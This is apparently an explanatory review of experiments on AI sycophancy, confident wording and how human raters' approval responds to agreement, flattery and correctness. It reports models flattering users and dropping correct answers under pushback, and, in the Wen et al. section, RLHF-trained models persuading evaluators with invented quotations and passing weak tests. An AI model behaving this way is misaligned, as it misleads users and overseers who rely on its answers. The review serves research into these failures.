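Most later work on sycophancy and approval builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first tested five AI assistants, which gave an argument better feedback when the user claimed to like it, often abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them, and went along with users who credited a poem to the wrong poet. All five had learned from human ratings, so the researchers looked for the same tendency in the ratings.

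They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or a better match for the user's views. Each comparison became a number φ, which was 1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if neither did. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

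$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and α is the weight of each feature. The regression was Bayesian, so it combined the data with a starting assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

The 23 labels predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points (a weight of 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not the strongest in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

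The weight on matching tells us how much better we can guess the winner once we know which answer fits the user's views, given the other 22 labels. For it to be the effect of matching, several further conditions would have to hold:

- There must be no aliasing from features outside the list. An answer that has understood the user's request better is likely to fit the user's views better too, and "understood the request" is hard to reduce to a label.
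- The label has to pick out agreement. It also covers the user's preferences, so a vegetarian recipe for someone who asked for one could count as a match. That would be a good reason to approve of the answer.
- GPT-4's labelling mistakes can't depend on anything else that sways raters.
- The pairs must provide enough overlap, and the effects of the features have to add up in the way the formula assumes.

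The data only partly meet the last condition. Sharma and colleagues labelled the user's stated and implied views separately, but the two weights were too correlated to trust individually, so they reported a combined effect. The starting assumption also pulls every weight towards zero, most strongly for features that seldom differ within a pair, so the ranking of features partly reflects how often each one varies.

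To estimate the causal effect of agreement on approval, a researcher would need pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with a given view, and would need to assign them randomly to people who hold that view.

### Agreeable falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that resembles this experiment but measures something else. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a sycophantic reply, which argued persuasively that the user was right, with two kinds of correction, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why.

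The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, as judged by another reward model, while the correction had no explanation. The reward model usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, although for the most difficult misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

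Five people compared each sycophantic reply with the fuller correction. They also tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. But they were not the users in the prompts, did not necessarily share the misconceptions, and could not look anything up. Their choices show whether a stranger can spot a well-argued falsehood, but not whether people reward an answer for agreeing with them.

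### Experiments that vary the answer

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They used four disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is in the wrong. In each dispute, forum users had sided against the person who posted it, but GPT-4o's response had supported that person.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the person who posted, read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong, and rated it. In the second, 801 people did the same, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat their actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

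People rated the supportive replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by an estimated 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9% to 15%. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered only the first and third experiments and reported a 9% increase for both. Participants in those two experiments also said they were 13% more likely to use the supportive model again for similar questions.

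The third experiment matters most here because people were judging answers about themselves. Its supportive model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so the experiment compared something like an ordinary chatbot with an unusually disapproving one. It had no neutral version. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as implied approval. We can't tell from these results whether support attracts people or condemnation puts them off.

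In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, in random order. One affirmed the person's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third raised objections. When the researchers asked which assistant people would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. The sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the affirming assistant was clearly the favourite of the three and probably the choice of a narrow majority.

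People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Results were similar in a separate experiment in which 391 people each talked to either an affirming or a neutral assistant. The affirming assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel recognised. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

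The appeal did not wear off during a three-week study, also by Ibrahim and colleagues. Most of the 1,364 participants had 12 conversations with the same type of assistant, and the rest had none. Those with the affirming assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral or challenging one did, and they increasingly felt that their assistant understood them.

A company deciding how agreeable its chatbot should be also needs a comparison with the model's default behavior. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no personality instructions. An "objective" persona was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user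 gave a good reason to change it. A soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and very gentle in its criticism, and a hard-sycophantic one put agreement before accuracy.

On five-point scales, people rated the less agreeable "objective" persona below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the default on any of these measures, so there was no sign that people rewarded extra agreeableness.

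Part of the reason may be that the ratings had little room to rise, since the default version's average satisfaction score was already 4.41 out of 5. The study also had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a gain of a quarter of a point.

The objective persona's lower ratings don't seem to reflect worse help. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly. However, this task was fairly easy and different from the discussions that produced the ratings.

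### A penalty for disagreement or for coldness

Personas change several features at once. Naveed and Fain tested theirs on standard sets of prompts, and the results show by how much:

| Version | Validates the user | Avoids direct disagreement | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 54.4% | 20.3% | 81.9% |
| Default | 78.4% | 81.1% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
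| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 90.5% | 71.6% | 8.7% |

The objective persona validated users less than the default did, disagreed with them more bluntly, and questioned their assumptions more often. Each difference was between 27 and 30 percentage points, and any of them could have made people respect the persona less. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the persona expressed it.

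The last two rows come closer to isolating the effect of agreement. The soft and hard personas validated users equally often and were equally indirect, but the hard one accepted users' assumptions more often and gave up correct answers far more readily. Its ratings in the discussions were only about 0.10 points higher for respect and 0.05 higher for satisfaction. Once a model validates nearly everybody, extra agreement seems to add very little to its ratings. This evidence is weak, since the percentages come from other prompts and the groups were small, but it suggests that validation or gentleness matters more than giving in.

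In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a cold tone explained the lower ratings of condemning replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the manner of a close friend, so that supportive and condemning replies each came in a friendly version and a machine-like one. If tone were the reason, the friendly versions should have been rated higher. After a correction for testing several outcomes, friendliness had no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to return. Coldness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in rated quality between supportive and condemning replies in this experiment.

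The supportive and condemning replies also differed in ways other than their verdicts. According to the 2025 preprint, the supportive replies were GPT-4o's own, while the condemning ones were rewrites that followed a Reddit commenter's arguments. Only the condemning replies in the original comparison had therefore passed through a rewriter, a problem that rewriting twice is meant to solve. In the live conversations, the supportive model encouraged users to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disapproving model did so much more often. Some users may have been reacting to this encouragement rather than to the verdict.

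The friendly versions did change one result. Support raised people's belief in the model's integrity less when the reply was friendly. In the regression, the gain was 0.61 points and the interaction was −0.57. If the 0.61 refers to the machine-like replies, as it would under the usual coding, the gain for friendly replies was only about 0.04.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when they varied agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions shifted towards the user's opinion, and two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version was complimentary and the other was neutral and professional. The table shows how authentic people found them on a seven-point scale:

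| | Presents both sides | Adopts the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the neutral model seem more authentic and the complimentary model less authentic. One participant said the model that agreed and gave compliments was like a "yes man". Another, whose model agreed in a neutral tone, thought it did so because his points were good. Praise may make people suspicious of agreement that they would otherwise take as a fair judgment of their arguments.

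The evidence for this is weak. The interaction is significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors are large enough that neither row shows a clear difference by itself. The interval for Cheng and colleagues' interaction also just reaches zero. The claim that agreement affects trust in opposite directions depends on Sun and Wang's further estimate of how much of the effect passes through authenticity. They randomised the model's behaviour, not how authentic people found it, so something else may have affected both perceived authenticity and trust.

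Their two factors were not fully separate either. The instructions for the complimentary versions suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", so even the complimentary version that presented both sides may have voiced some agreement. The neutral versions were instructed to be concise and professional, which could make them shorter and more formal, and Sun and Wang acknowledge the second of these problems. Participants also hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for traits such as warmth and friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81. This gap of 0.16 is about the size of its standard error, which seems inconsistent with the statistically significant result that Sun and Wang report for it.

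Agreement and compliments affected different reactions. People whose model adopted their opinion felt less irritated and resistant (2.09 versus 2.75), while compliments made the model seem more like human company (4.10 versus 3.56). Measuring only overall satisfaction with a product would combine these reactions into one number.

### Where more flattery stops helping

Most of these experiments compare two or three levels of sycophancy, and their results depend on which levels the researchers pick. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compares five: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About 1,000 people read descriptions of work or personal conflicts, each followed by a reply at one of these levels, and rated the AI on seven-point scales.

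Ratings of trust and competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and lower for more critical or more flattering ones. Perceived warmth also peaked at the affirmative level in most conditions, so praise beyond that level usually made the AI seem less warm. However, the warmth scale included sincerity as well as warmth and friendliness, so a loss of perceived sincerity could account for part of the fall.

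This curve helps reconcile the other findings. Cheng and colleagues compared condemnation with GPT-4o's usual support, a comparison that probably spans the rising part of the curve. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas started from a default that already validated users 78% of the time. If that default is near the peak, more sycophancy shouldn't raise ratings. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a relationship-seeking persona was most appealing at moderate strength.

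Conflicts over personal relationships were an exception, with perceived warmth rising again at the hyper-sycophantic level. People who feel hurt by someone close to them may welcome one-sided support that would seem absurd in a dispute about a project plan. The level of validation that earns the most approval may therefore depend on the conversation, and a chatbot that people use mostly for personal advice could earn approval for flattery that would count against it in an office.

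Yu and Rau's levels change tone and opinion together. The critical replies are corrective and unsupportive, and the hyper-sycophantic ones are effusive, deferential and in full agreement, so the decline at the top could come from excessive praise, excessive agreement, or the combination that Sun and Wang's participants seem to have distrusted. Each participant also rated several replies, and people who have just read a balanced one may notice flattery that they would accept from the only assistant they use. Trust and competence also differ from approval, because someone can doubt an assistant's judgment and still enjoy talking to it.

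### How far the bundle has been divided

Taken as a bundle, agreement and validation do cause approval, at least when the alternative is criticism. The separate contributions are much less certain.

The case for agreement is the best developed, because Cheng and colleagues found a gap in rated quality that a friendlier tone did not explain. But they compared agreement with explicit condemnation, and people dislike being told their behaviour was unacceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided that problem by giving all three assistants the same instructions on tone and formatting. However, they used a second model call to remove validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's answers, so it lacked emotional validation as well as agreement. People said they chose the affirming assistant because it understood them, which fits validation at least as well as agreement.

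Praise has been studied least. None of these experiments adds a compliment on the user's work while keeping the answer's opinions, warmth and length the same. A researcher could easily run one by taking honest feedback on people's writing, adding either a sentence of praise or an equally long and friendly sentence without praise, and randomly choosing which version each writer receives.

Agreement allows an even cleaner test, because the same words agree with one person and contradict another. A researcher could write one answer in favour of self-driving cars and one against, and show each to supporters and opponents at random. Sun and Wang chose the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly split, with 45% of people in their pretest positive and 40% negative. Suppose that agreement is worth 0.3 points, and that the answer in favour happens to be warmer, which is worth 0.4 to everyone:

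| | Answer in favour | Answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Opponents | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Supporters rate the answer that agrees with them 0.7 points higher than the other, and opponents rate the answer that agrees with them 0.1 points lower. Averaging the two differences gives the true effect of agreement, 0.3 points. Each answer agrees with one group and disagrees with the other, so the average cancels out the effects of warmth, length, formatting and anything else that both groups value equally.

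The design would fail if, for example, opponents of self-driving cars cared less about warmth than supporters did. It would also count any tendency to find arguments for one's own side more convincing as an effect of agreement. That tendency may be a large part of why people approve of answers that agree with them, since few people think an answer is flattering when they believe it is right.

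## Confidence and correctness

People readily believe answers that agree with them, and they often believe an answer because it sounds confident, though they also say they want the facts right. Chen and colleagues report that when PRISM participants scored how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them, being factual and informative averaged 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness at 89.6. But raters can't see correctness on the screen as they can see a bulleted list. Those who don't already know the answer have to infer correctness from cues, and confident wording is one of the easiest cues to produce.

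### Stated confidence, tone and calibration

An answer can state a level of confidence, as in "I'm 90% sure it's Nouakchott", or convey it through tone. "It's Nouakchott" states no level of confidence but sounds certain. The stated confidence and the tone can conflict, as when an answer opens with "I may be wrong" and then continues in an authoritative tone for three paragraphs.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first model's answers all include "I'm sure". Only 50 of the second model's answers include "I'm sure", and 45 of those are right. The other 50 include "I'm not sure", and 15 of those are right. The second model is far more useful, but a rater can't tell that from a single answer.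 If raters simply prefer "I'm sure", the second model loses approval on the 50 answers that include a useful warning.

Even trained coders can disagree about how confident a text is. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). Their agreement was initially 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 1.0 only after they reread their definitions, which ordinary raters don't have, and scored the answers again.

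Counting hedging words is a rough way to measure how confident an answer sounds. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal confidence, the confidence it expresses in words, and the confidence a reader perceives. In the study, GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence, and 67.5% of the English ones contained a term from a standard list of hedges. Some of the others were meant to sound confident, so the absence of a listed term doesn't always mean the list missed a hedge. However, the list can't distinguish the four levels.

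Readers and models may also attach different probabilities to the same word. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean about 80%, while people take it to mean 65%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds a smaller difference, with models ranking probability words in the same order as people but assigning them somewhat higher probabilities. A model that is right about 80% of the time when it says "likely" could therefore still leave readers with too little confidence in its answers.

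### How far correctness can affect approval

A rater who doesn't check a multiplication can't reward the right product. Most raters catch some errors, though, and a little algebra shows how much their approval can then depend on correctness. Let p be the number of points a rater deducts for an error they believe they have found. Let d be the share of wrong answers in which they believe they have found one, and f the share of right answers in which they mistakenly believe so. If right and wrong answers are otherwise alike, correctness raises the average rating by

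$$p\,(d - f)$$

If raters deduct 2 points for every error they think they see, a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% give correctness an effect of only 0.4 points. An effect this small therefore doesn't show that raters care little about the truth. The natural effect of correctness can be larger, since correct answers may also be clearer.

People are often poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. They rated correct answers 3.77 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. On a separate measure of how positively they felt towards the answers, correct ones scored 2.4 standard deviations higher. That gap is too large for answers they could barely tell apart, so they had probably learned by then which ones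 were correct. If so, they cared a great deal about correctness once they knew.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports a similar failure to tell good answers from flawed ones. Participants rated how difficult each answer would be to follow and how confident they would feel following it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference, though probably not a large one.

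### Answers with planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, deliberately varying the number and seriousness of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length. They then edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. A minor error might be an invented name or a wrong number. Major errors included advice to deal with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and by practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

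Two groups compared the answers in pairs:

- The crowd consisted of 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with long and nearly spotless records. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing.
- The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They took about two minutes per pair and judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their figures are less precise. Their expertise was in reading English, not in the subjects of the questions.

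Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings. The Elo system, used in chess, is another form of the Bradley–Terry model. A 66-point lead means an expected score of 59%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Approximate words | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1032 | 1024 |
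| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with poor grammar | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 937 | 832 |

A correct answer would score about 59% with the crowd and 83% with the experts against an answer of the same length with several major errors. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd, nearly twice as much as adding several major errors did. With the experts, major errors lowered the rating by 270 points, and halving the length lowered it by 133.

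People don't need to do research to see that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of the crowd's indifference. Many of the workers may have skimmed the answers. The table roughly matches what skimming would produce, with all the ratings pushed towards 1000 but length affected least, because a person can see it at a glance.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This didn't make the crowd noticeably better at finding errors. On accuracy alone, the crowd rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. The experts rated these two groups 253 points apart. The crowd also rated long correct answers at 1056 for accuracy, well above short correct ones. So people's ratings of accuracy don't necessarily measure it.

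### Persuasive wrong answers

A model's real errors come with arguments supporting them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged two models before and after training on a stand-in for human approval. One model wrote programs. The other answered questions about long stories and articles by choosing between two options and defending its choice.

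For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 fluent English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it with their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Approval here means that a person thought the answer was more likely right than wrong, so it measures belief rather than enjoyment.

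| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't reflect a change in which questions the model failed. People used the full three minutes with both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the result either.

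Confident wording doesn't seem to have been the main reason for people's approval. In one published example, both versions of an answer open with the same mild "I think", but the later version persuaded a reader with invented quotations full of statistics. Other answers kept to one line of argument where the earlier model had contradicted itself halfway through. The trained model's programs were harder to read. They also tended to pass the few simple tests that people wrote, as might be expected, since Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

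Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The reward model for the reading task was never given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The model being trained was usually given only a fragment, and in about 86–88% of cases the fragment did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, the new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training. Without the full stories, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

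The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgments. Their results make it doubtful that ordinary training would mislead people as much as this training did, but they don't refute the finding that people approved of 70% of one set of wrong answers and 47% of another, on the same questions and in the same time. Rewarding a model for sounding right when it can't know the answer is unrealistic training, but it is quite a good way to find out what makes people accept an error.

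### Assertive wording and the errors people notice

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the tone of AI answers, which were news summaries, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions. Their raters were native English speakers recruited through the website Prolific, all with perfect approval records from earlier tasks.

The first analysis used a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowered an answer's overall score. One group of people checked 900 answers for these errors, and a different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less. Four types had no estimated effect, but each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the result doesn't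 show whether people mind, for example, harmful content.

The low weight on factual errors has several possible explanations. The people giving scores may not have minded the errors, or may have missed them because nobody had told them to look. The labels were also noisy, which shrinks a regression weight. Annotators agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about any other type, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Indifference seems the least likely explanation, given how highly people say they value factual answers.

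To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong prompt. The annotators correctly marked these down as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression and then find faults to match it. An impression formed from tone could have the same effect.

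For the main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer in one of four styles. The answers had to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; authoritative, assertive and persuasive; in simple language, as if for a child; or in complex, technical language. Including those written with no style instruction, there were 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

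| Style instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least accurate, but the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and about twice as many in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers reported errors at about 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive answers, compared with 57% for cautious ones. The complexity of the answers did not significantly affect how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

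These figures are uncertain. Three hundred answers across five styles is about 60 per style, so the reported 24.6% and 12.5% correspond to roughly 14 and 6 errors, a difference that could be due to chance. The change in the gap between the two groups, from 5.4 points to 22.3, is about twice its standard error by a rough calculation. The researchers also knew their hypothesis and say their labels are not strictly unbiased.

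The effect on approval is even less clear. The assertive and complex answers scored slightly higher for overall quality than the default ones, and the cautious answers scored lowest. Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made the remaining answers shorter. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with this instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Raters may have marked down such answers because they lacked the requested information, not because they sounded cautious.

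The models in this experiment, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B Chat, date from 2023. Current models make different mistakes, probably fewer and harder to spot, so the error rates won't apply to them. The later experiments described below are relevant to parts of the finding, but none repeats the design.

### How people respond to hedges

A hedge is much easier to isolate than a cautious manner, because a researcher can put "I'm not sure, but" in front of an answer and leave the rest alone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". People then chose to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident and about 10% when it was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The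 answer is" about as often as on confident ones, so people seem to treat the lack of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking up the answer.

- When Marvin was confident only if right and hesitant only if wrong, people made the best choice 97% of the time.
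- When Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, people relied on such answers 73% of the time. They chose well in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin was by then perfectly calibrated.
- When Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on, people chose well in 66% of those rounds but 98% of the later ones.

Overconfidence thus did more lasting damage than excessive caution. The groups were small. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove spammers, which probably makes people look more skilful than they are.

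Hedges can help people answer more accurately even when they carry no information about which AI answers are right. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine whose hedges did not depend on whether it was right. According to the summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the AI's answer and their willingness to act on it. The hedges may have helped simply by making people less inclined to copy the AI.

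UC Irvine (2025), describing the work of Steyvers and colleagues, also reports that wording that conveys uncertainty can help people judge an answer's accuracy. The researchers distinguish two gaps between a model and its users. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can narrow the calibration gap just by lowering people's trust overall, but it narrows the discrimination gap only if the hedges appear on the wrong answers.

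*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the placement of hedges matters in a collaborative task with an AI partner. The researchers first added hedges only to the AI turns they knew were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. They then added hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on the wrong turns, a change that could be chance, and from 87% to 49% on the correct ones. If each turn had the same number of judges, the hedges prevented about as many acceptances of correct turns (13 × 0.37 = 4.8) as of wrong ones (29 × 0.16 = 4.6).

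*Why Bother Me Again?* cites an experiment outside AI in which disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect on readers.

Most of these experiments measured reliance or belief. Lower reliance doesn't have to mean lower approval, since someone may be grateful for a warning that makes them rely on the answer less. Zhou and colleagues studied approval using four datasets, one of them synthetic, that were used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

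The differences are small, and they are only associations. An answer that includes "I'm not sure" may lose because the rest of it is worse. The reward model's scores are harder to explain that way, because the researchers gave it only the openings of answers. It scored plain statements 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Newer reward models have a similar tendency. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

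### Does confidence win approval by hiding errors?

The worry behind much of this research can be set out as an argument:

1. Raters mark an answer down when they notice an error.
2. They miss many errors.
3. They miss more of them when the wording is confident.
4. Confident wording therefore raises the ratings of wrong answers.
5. This is why confident answers get more approval overall.

Wu and Aji's results with experts agree with the first premise, and the second is well supported. The evidence for the third comes mainly from Hosking and colleagues, whose cautious answers were also shorter and vaguer. Such answers contain fewer claims in which a rater could miss an error, so length and vagueness, rather than tone, may explain part of the smaller gap for cautious answers. The fourth step follows if the first three hold, unless very assertive wording sounds like bluster to some readers and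 loses as much approval as it gains.

The fifth step of the argument goes too far, because confidence does more than hide errors. If it only hid errors, it would not affect acceptance of correct answers, but hedges reduced acceptance of the AI partner's correct turns at least as much as they reduced acceptance of its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues' first participants still relied on confident wording nine times as often, even though they saw no answer whose faults it could have hidden.

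A simpler explanation is that people treat confidence as evidence that an answer is right. They believe confident answers more whether or not they are correct, so when one is wrong, its confidence seems to have hidden the error. People do the same with doctors and plumbers, and it is reasonable as long as those who sound sure are usually right.

Confident AI answers are correct more often than hedged ones, but confidence is weak evidence of correctness. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, 53% of the confident answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A person who relied on the confident answers in Marvin's game would earn about 6 points per 100 questions. *Wrong with Confidence* finds that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge,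 so someone who checked only hedged answers would catch about a quarter of the errors.

The rival account therefore supports the raters' reasoning more than the ratings themselves, because raters who prefer confident answers may be following a rule that works moderately well on ordinary text. The rule stops working when something other than knowledge determines how confident an answer sounds, as Hosking and colleagues' instructions did, and it lets a developer gain approval without making answers more accurate. Confidence could also become a much better cue to correctness. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a training method that rewards calibrated confidence and reduced calibration error by up to 90% without loss of accuracy. Raters would usually be right to trust that model's confident answers.

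None of these studies settles whether people also like a confident tone for its own sake. To find out, a researcher could tell raters which answers are correct and then show them confident and hedged versions with the same content. If raters value a confident tone only as evidence of correctness, its effect should mostly disappear. Any remaining preference could be a taste for the tone or a fair objection to hedging a true claim.

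### Expertise, time and sources

The studies differ in how well equipped their raters were to find errors:

| Raters | Time | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers | No stated limit | Instructions to use Wikipedia or Google | Reported factual errors in 4.3% of default answers; the researchers found 20.3% |
| Wu and Aji's crowd | At least 20 seconds a pair | None provided | Correct answers score 59% against major errors |
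| Wu and Aji's experts | About 2 minutes a pair | None provided | Correct answers score 83% against major errors |
| Wen and colleagues' readers | 3 minutes | The full passage | Approved 41–47% of wrong answers before training, 65–70% after |
| Wen and colleagues' programmers | 10 minutes | Running the program | Approved 30% of wrong programs before training, 48% after |

Expertise and time probably help, but the table doesn't establish this, because the tasks differ and no study in it randomly assigned raters to more or less time. Even within Wu and Aji's study, the experts differed from the crowd in education, working conditions and time spent, so we can't say how much of their better performance came from knowing more.

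Access to a source helps little if people don't have time to read it. Wen and colleagues' passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, enough to skim the passage or search it for a phrase. If an answer included a convincing quotation, real or invented, they could accept it without doing either.

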